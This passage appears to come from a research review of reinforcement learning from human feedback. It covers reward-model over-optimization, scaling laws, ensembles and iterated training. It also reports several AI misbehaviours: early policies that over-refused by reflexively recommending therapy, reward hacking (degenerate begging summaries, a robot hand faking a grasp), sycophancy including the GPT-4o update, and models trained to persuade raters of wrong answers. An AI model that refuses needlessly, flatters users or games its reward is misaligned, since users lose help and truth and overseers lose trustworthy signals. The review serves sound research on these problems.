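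Reinforcement learning made the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness worse. Many early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise. The likely cause is that a refusal such as "I can't answer that" earns a very good harmlessness score and is much easier to learn than giving useful help.

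The data collection method added to the problem. Raters always chose the more harmful response, so each conversation became more harmful as it went on. After the first exchange, the comparisons taught the model what to avoid but contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the model to act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and advised others to have raters choose the best response instead.

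Some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness remained in the final models. Raters who judged only helpfulness preferred models trained for helpfulness alone, but it was far easier to get harmful responses from those models. The researchers expected the conflict to shrink in larger models but not disappear.

A separate filter could handle some refusals. The team built a detector that measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from those of ordinary helpful requests. Given a harmful and a harmless prompt, it rated the harmful one as farther from ordinary requests about 85% of the time, without having seen any harmful examples. Training it with ten harmful examples raised this to 94%.

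The team trained two policies for helpfulness on equal amounts of data to test whether the later batches were better or just added volume. One used 44,000 comparisons from the first batch, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that it helps to collect comparisons between better responses, but the mixture also included the best-of-16 batch, so the result does not isolate the effect of weekly updates.

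The team also hired professional writers to compose exemplary conversations. Raters preferred the responses of the model trained for both goals to the writers' responses 56% of the time, and those of the helpfulness-only model 51% of the time. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions". The same model told one of the researchers that five is greater than seven. The study's human evaluations measure how helpful a response seemed in conversation, and their main weakness is that raters did not check facts closely and often preferred responses with links that did not work.

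### What reinforcement learning added to demonstrations

All five studies compared a trained policy with something weaker, but most of the comparisons changed several things at once. Ouyang and colleagues came closest to separating the steps. Raters liked the models trained with reinforcement learning most, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with the introductory text, and plain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also compared the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks with instructions.

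| Opponent, 175 billion parameters | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with introductory text | 71% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% ± 4 |
| SFT model | 73.4% ± 2 |

InstructGPT's win rate of 73.4% over the SFT model is a substantial gain. The rest of the improvement is harder to divide between prompting and fine-tuning. InstructGPT beat the prompted model and the SFT model by about the same margin, which on its own would suggest that a good prompt helped as much as fine-tuning on 13,000 demonstrations. Win rates against different opponents are also not fully consistent. The SFT model beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these win rates together imply that InstructGPT should have beaten the FLAN model about 87% of the time, but it did so only 78% of the time.

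The models compared in the 73.4% figure also differed in training data as well as algorithm. The SFT model learned from the demonstrations alone, while InstructGPT also benefited from rankings of responses to 33,000 further prompts. Some of the gain may come from this additional human work, and raters might have achieved part of it by writing more demonstrations instead of ranking responses.

Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own study. A fair test would have spent as many hours on writing excellent summaries as on comparing them, and then fine-tuned a model on the results, but they considered this prohibitively expensive. The omission could have mattered a great deal. Their supervised model earned the top mark 20% of the time, almost as often as the Reddit users' summaries it was trained on, which earned it 23% of the time. The model had little room to improve by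 imitating those summaries, but it might have gained more from better ones.

In a small test in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues added reinforcement learning to a model that had already learned from demonstrations. With those raters and that model, reinforcement learning did not correct the errors left by imitation. The number of accurate summaries out of 30 rose only from 8 to 11 for Reddit and from 19 to 20 for news, which could easily be chance. The model also copied more than before, though it still lifted whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit and 30% for news, far less than the policy that started from plain GPT-2.

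Bai and colleagues used no demonstrations by raters. They put example conversations in front of ordinary text, recorded the probabilities that the pre-trained model gave each token, and trained the model to give the same probabilities without the examples. They describe this step, called context distillation, as much closer to prompting than to fine-tuning on demonstrations. The rest of the training used comparisons and reinforcement learning. Demonstrations are therefore not essential when the pre-trained model can respond sensibly given a few examples.

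There are also general reasons to expect more from comparisons than from imitation. As Stiennon and colleagues point out, the next-token loss treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same kind of error. It also pushes the model to copy bad demonstrations along with good ones. Comparisons work even for tasks that nobody can demonstrate, such as a one-legged robot's backflip.

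### Whether a few good examples are enough

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) challenged the need for the later stages. They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and ability in pre-training, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. People judged its responses at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65% of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%.

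InstructGPT's results give this view some support. The FLAN and T0 models were trained on about a million examples each and still performed worse than an SFT model trained on about 13,000, so the choice of examples can matter far more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues explain that public datasets favor tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

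But *LIMA* does not show that reinforcement learning adds nothing. Its model and DaVinci003 had different pre-training, so the 65% figure reflects both the starting models and the later training. A direct test would take the model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, train it further on comparisons, and ask people whether it had improved. People also strictly preferred GPT-4's responses in the remaining 57% of cases.

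Human ratings can also overstate what imitation has achieved. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's responses. Raters at first found the results competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. This is evidence against relying on style, and it is consistent with the claim in *LIMA* that ability comes mostly from the pre-trained model.

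Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) accepted part of the argument but drew a different conclusion in *Llama 2*, their report on Meta's family of chat models. They stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540 because they had found that a limited number of good ones worked better than millions of poorer ones. By then the fine-tuned model's responses were often as good as those the raters wrote by hand, so more demonstrations would have helped little. The researchers had the raters spend their time comparing responses instead.

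## Over-optimization: when a higher score means worse answers

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before the reward model's scores stopped being useful. They used PPO to train several summarization policies, each with a different penalty for drifting from the supervised model, and asked raters to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Policies that drifted a little wrote better summaries, as their scores predicted. Policies that drifted further were over-optimized. They scored higher still, but raters liked their summaries less, and eventually the scores became anti-correlated with the raters' preferences.

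One heavily trained policy had drifted about 250 nats, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the policies behind the study's main results. It summarized a post about a landlord who had not repaired a fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and finished with "pls halp". Its other published summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, but they reused many of the same words, and most ended by begging for help. The begging may have come from a bias in the reward model. When "What should I do?" was added to summaries from a forum where people don't ask for advice, a reward model of the same size scored the altered version higher about two times in three.

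### Luck and unfamiliar text

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies this to reward models and distinguishes several ways the measure can fail, two of which matter most here.

One is selection on noise. Suppose that a response's true quality is $X$ and that the reward model's score is $X + Z$, where $Z$ is an independent random error. If both follow bell curves with an average of zero, the expected quality of a response that scores $s$ is

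$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and error vary equally, a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1. Choosing the highest score favors responses whose scores error has raised, as well as good ones. Expected quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise makes the score overstate quality but doesn't make further optimization harmful.

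The other failure occurs when the policy writes text unlike anything in the comparisons. If longer answers were always better among the responses that raters saw, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The policy then learns to write answers whose scores have little to do with their quality, and quality can fall. A curve that turns downward, like the one for summaries, therefore suggests that the policy is writing unfamiliar text, or at least that the reward model's errors are not normally distributed.

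### Measuring the pressure of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling can also over-optimize, although it doesn't involve any training. Drawing more responses raises the chance of finding one that the reward model scores too highly. Comparing best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning requires its KL divergence from the reference model, which can be calculated with an exact formula.

Rank the reference model's responses to a prompt by score, and let $u$ be the share of them that score lower than a given response. For a response drawn at random, $u$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its probability density is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between these densities:

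$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$. This assumes that no two responses tie. For $n = 1{,}000$ the divergence is $6.91 - 1.00 \approx 5.9$ nats, and drawing ten times as many responses adds about 2.3 nats. Reaching the 14 nats of Stiennon and colleagues' larger final policy would take about 3.3 million responses to each prompt.

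However, policies with equal divergence may not be equally optimized. When Stiennon and colleagues matched best-of-n and PPO policies by average reward, raters found their summaries about equally good, but the PPO policies had diverged further. Gao and colleagues saw the same difference. A policy can change in ways that increase its divergence without affecting its score.

### Why reward rises with the square root

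Bai and colleagues explain the roughly linear relation between the score and the square root of the KL divergence by considering small changes to the starting policy. That policy was not trained for this reward, so a small change in a useful direction raises the reward in proportion to the size of the change. The KL divergence is at its minimum at the starting policy, so it initially grows with the square of the change. For small changes, the gain in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence.

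The researchers took the straight line as a sign that most of their training stayed in this small-change range. They speculated that training in this range only makes some existing behaviors more common, and that a departure from the line might indicate new skills. They also noted that policies of different sizes gave roughly parallel lines, so it might be possible to predict a larger policy's reward from a smaller one's training run.

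The straight line describes the reward model's own score. Bai and colleagues tested when that score became misleading by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and checked them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. The test needs no new labels, but it misses any error that both models learn from their halves of the data.

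Real raters also liked the later policies less than the scores predicted. Over-optimization caused only part of this gap. Much of the gap arose because raters' live conversations differed from the prompts used to calculate the scores.

### Gao's scaling laws

Measuring the whole rise and fall in answer quality with human raters would take an enormous number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a penalty for drifting from the initial policy, and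 tracked the gold score.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's average gold reward at zero. Two simple formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, with different values for each method. This $\beta$ is not the penalty weight that earlier sections also call $\beta$. In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the early rise and $\beta$ sets the later decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to unfamiliar text, while selection on noise lowers $\alpha$.

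Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | $\alpha - 2\beta d$ | $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$ |
| Position of the peak | $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Return to the starting level | $d = \alpha / \beta$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

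With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. The gain falls to zero at 25 nats. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward peaks at $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, or about 55 nats, with a gain of 1.48. That gain falls to zero at about 400 nats. Whatever the constants, the gain reaches zero at 4 times the peak's divergence for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

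Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then accurately predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The researchers tried versions without the infinite slope, but one predicted later results less well and another needed an extra constant.

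### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores. Their fitted $\beta$ fell smoothly with parameter count, and for reinforcement learning a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size. More comparisons also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, while a single pass through 8,000 did substantially better.

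Policy size had little effect on over-optimization, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner.

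The penalty for drifting acted like early stopping, making the policy settle closer to its starting point. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so the gap between them widened. On this evidence, a developer could get the same benefit by training without the penalty and stopping in time. The researchers warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

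One of their examples also shows the limits of a gold model. Given 10 responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 responses, it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an account of potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the correct answer's. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from another reward model, so human ratings could peak earlier or later.

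### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence the policy may use, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The proof uses a simplified model, which assumes that the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any given prompt, a fraction $p$ of these responses is suitable. The policy is given the comparisons and then picks a response. Its average gain $\Delta$ has two upper bounds.

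The divergence sets one of them. A policy that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate on the rare excellent responses, even if it knows which they are. A standard inequality gives, for any positive number $t$,

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is the square-root relation again.

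The data set the other ceiling. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and in this simplified world they reveal nothing about the rest. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best suitable response among those $2M$. The highest of $m$ draws from a bell curve lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, which leads to the limit

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}.$$

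To show that a policy can come close to these ceilings, the researchers compare about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses in every pairing, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For 100,000 comparisons, that is 447 responses. The policy draws a random group of suitable responses from this set and picks the highest-ranked one. The group is small enough to keep the policy within the divergence limit. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling, even when the labels are noisy.

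By this formula, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons multiplies the achievable gain by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 100{,}000}{\log 10{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{5}{4}} \approx 1.12.$$

Ignoring constants, increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the achievable gain by about 12%, and increasing it again to a million adds about 10%. To get these gains, the policy must also be allowed to diverge further. Each tenfold increase in data raises $\log M$ by 2.3 nats, so the permitted divergence should rise by the same amount, which for best-of-n means drawing ten times as many responses. If the limit on divergence is already the tighter constraint, collecting more comparisons doesn't help.

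Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 real prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, sampled 600 responses to each from a small language model, and paired the responses to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and measured the highest gold reward they could get by optimizing against each proxy on 128 new prompts. They optimized in two ways: best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses, and reweighting the same responses with the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

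For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. Across all the settings, including some in which about a third of the labels were wrong, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ line explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. This is strong evidence that the returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the square root, because a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the first test and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels.

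The work has three limits as a practical guide. The researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. A developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts may see a different improvement. The proof assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about a third, whereas a real reward model is useful because it generalizes. The ceiling levels off instead of falling, so the rule describes how high the peak is but not how much answers worsen past it. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and trained policies as what to test next.

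### Scores from several reward models

If reward models trained with different random seeds make different mistakes, disagreement between them can be a sign that a score is unreliable. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the seed. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

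| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 4.0 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| B | 1.3, 1.4, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

The mean ranks A higher because of one unusually high score. The other two rules are pessimistic, meaning they lower a score when the evidence for it is weak, and both rank B higher.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. With best-of-n, using an ensemble of 44-million-parameter reward models instead of a single one raised the final gold score by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The two pessimistic rules showed no over-optimization with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, but the mean did when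 labels were noisy.

PPO was harder to control. The pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization, but removing it also required a small penalty for drifting, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which was strong enough to remove much of the policy's improvement. The ensembles still helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy.

Fine-tuning five copies takes much less compute than pre-training a larger reward model, but every response then needs five scores. Merging several models into one, which *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists among the current remedies, avoids the extra scoring. Neither approach helps when all the models make the same mistake, as they often will if they share pre-training and comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues were more guarded than Coste's team. They concluded in the title of their 2023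 paper, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

There is also a theoretical case for pessimism. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that, for a simple class of rewards, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant responses well enough. However, pessimism also penalizes good answers that are unusual.

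### Fresh comparisons

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes deals with unfamiliar text more directly. Bai and colleagues adopted weekly updates after finding that their reward models were least reliable at high scores, where they had little data. The new comparisons were harder to learn from, and their final reward model predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on responses from the starting model but 67% of the time on responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. They also worried that these policies write less varied text, so they showed raters responses from several versions of the policy at once.

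Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and the constants stay the same, the final gold reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

In the invented reinforcement learning example, four rounds would raise the gain at $d = 7.4$ from 1.48 to about 3.5. The rounds shrink only the part of the loss that $\beta$ describes, and selection on noise continues in every round.

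*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Over-optimization decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth. The biggest improvement came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far instead of only the latest batch. Restarting each round from the SFT model was also safer than continuing from the previous policy, which often could not recover from early over-optimization, but restarting discards the earlier policy's progress.

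These remedies work best together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that limiting the policy's drift does not repair an unreliable reward, and that a better-shaped reward can still fail under enough optimization. A developer with a fixed budget could reasonably use a small ensemble and a mild penalty within each round, then spend the rest on comparisons of the latest policy's responses. The split-data test and periodic human ratings can also show when to stop.

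All the gold-model experiments treat the labels as correct by definition, so they can't show what happens when people misjudge an answer. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback in 2017, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people watching approved, so even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded the trick.

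## Faults learned from raters: length, flattery, persuasion and sameness

A reward model that predicted raters' judgments perfectly would still have given the robot hand's trick a high score, because the people watching approved of it. Language models have learned similar faults from raters' own choices, so a more accurate reward model can reproduce them. Over-optimization differs in that it exploits errors in the reward model's predictions.

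### Length

Stiennon and colleagues' reward model was almost as good as people at recognizing small edits that improved a summary, except when the edit also shortened it. The model scored these shorter versions higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred them 76.4% of the time. The gap suggests that the model had learned to use length as a sign of quality. Longer summaries usually cover more of a post, so relying on length works for most comparisons.

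A policy can make a response longer more easily than it can make it more insightful. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, length accounted for only part of the policy's gains, but in other settings it has made responses worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on users' votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The policy trained against it wrote long responses of lower quality.

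Developers can limit the problem by comparing responses of similar length, as Stiennon and colleagues tried to do. The problem persists, since judges in 2026 still score lower on RM-Bench, where style can mislead them, than on the original RewardBench.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, usually by agreeing with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

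To see whether raters encourage flattery, researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then used these features to predict the raters' choices and were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of a rater's choice, other things being equal. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

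A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The researchers generated 4,096 responses agreeing with each one and kept the response that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored this false response above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the false response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were not the users who stated the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up, so many of their errors probably came from not knowing the answer rather than from enjoying flattery.

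In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the agreement in preference data is appropriate, because users are often right. They graded how strongly responses agreed with the user in three public datasets, including Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a website, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from raters in five countries.

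| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equal | Preferred response agrees less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gaps were often largest where the user's claim was valid. On false claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How much raters favor agreement therefore depends heavily on who they are and what they are asked to judge. The study examined labels but did not train models on them, and training can magnify a small preference.

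### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and let $p$ be the probability that the reference model agrees. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones. The formula for the best policy under the KL penalty then gives

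$$\pi^*(\text{agree}) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{agree}) = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the reference model almost never agrees with the false claim, $p$ is close to zero and there is little agreement to amplify.

The same reward model can reduce sycophancy under light training and increase it under heavy training, because the formula averages exponentials, so a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 4. Agreeing responses average only 0.4, so corrections score higher on average. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time, the best policy agrees 28% of the time at $\beta = 4$ and 50% of the time at $\beta = 1$, where the penalty is weaker.

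To test real reward models, the researchers took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Increasing $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling made the chosen response more sycophantic on those prompts and more truthful on the others. This split helps explain why some kinds of sycophancy rose and others fell when Sharma and colleagues optimized against Claude 2's reward model.

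Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement. It subtracts $\beta \ln(m_1/m_0)$ from the score of every response that agrees with a false claim, whenever that amount is positive. In the example at $\beta = 1$, subtracting 0.85 brings agreement back to 30%. The correction needs a program that can recognize such responses, including those that agree only by implication, and the policy may learn to agree in ways the program misses. They have not tested the correction in training, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

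They also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. If so, Bai and colleagues' design would tend to increase sycophancy, since raters wrote the prompts themselves.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

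The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included new uses of memory and fresher data. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

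The checks before release relied on much the same kind of approval. The model did well on automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good.

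Models vary widely in how easily they give in to users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, messages written to invite agreement, and the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Because the users were synthetic, these figures can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often real users meet the problem. The results suggest that assistants with access to a user's history need testing with that history in place.

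### Persuasion

A rater who cannot check an answer has to judge it by how convincing it seems. Wen and colleagues tested whether training on such judgments makes wrong answers more convincing. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems, both tasks with known correct answers. For the questions, they used two reward models trained on people's judgments. For the programs, they imitated a hurried rater by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. People then judged responses from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

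Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the responses became hardly any more correct. People also accepted more of the wrong ones.

| Task and reward | Wrong responses accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their wrong responses misled people far less often.

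Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. The reward models for the passage task never received the passage, so they could reward only plausible arguments. The policy received a passage cut so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, so it could still learn to sound correct but not to answer correctly.

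When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage and switched to a newer Llama model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy returned to about the level of guessing, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also found cut-off prompts in the programming task, but in a smaller share of cases.

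The human results are still good evidence that these particular models became more misleading, but we can't infer much from them about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a competent developer would give the reward model the passage. The experiment does, however, resemble tasks in which neither raters nor the reward model can verify an answer, and such tasks become more common as models take on work that few people can check. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

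### Sameness

Someone who asks a model trained with RLHF for ten stories may get ten similar ones. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites work by Robert Kirk and colleagues showing that RLHF reduces variety among responses to one prompt and across prompts. To find where variety is lost, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each training stage. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives changes as a share of the pre-trained model's variety.

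| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, trained to reason before answering | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, trained to answer directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Some of this loss of variety is welcome, because it comes from the model making fewer mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct responses, 38% of the loss remained on one programming test and 83% on a test of following exact instructions. In creative writing, training reduced the variety among the 16 stories from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories to about 2.6. A language model acting as judge still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time, so a developer who looks at one response at a time would see only improvement.

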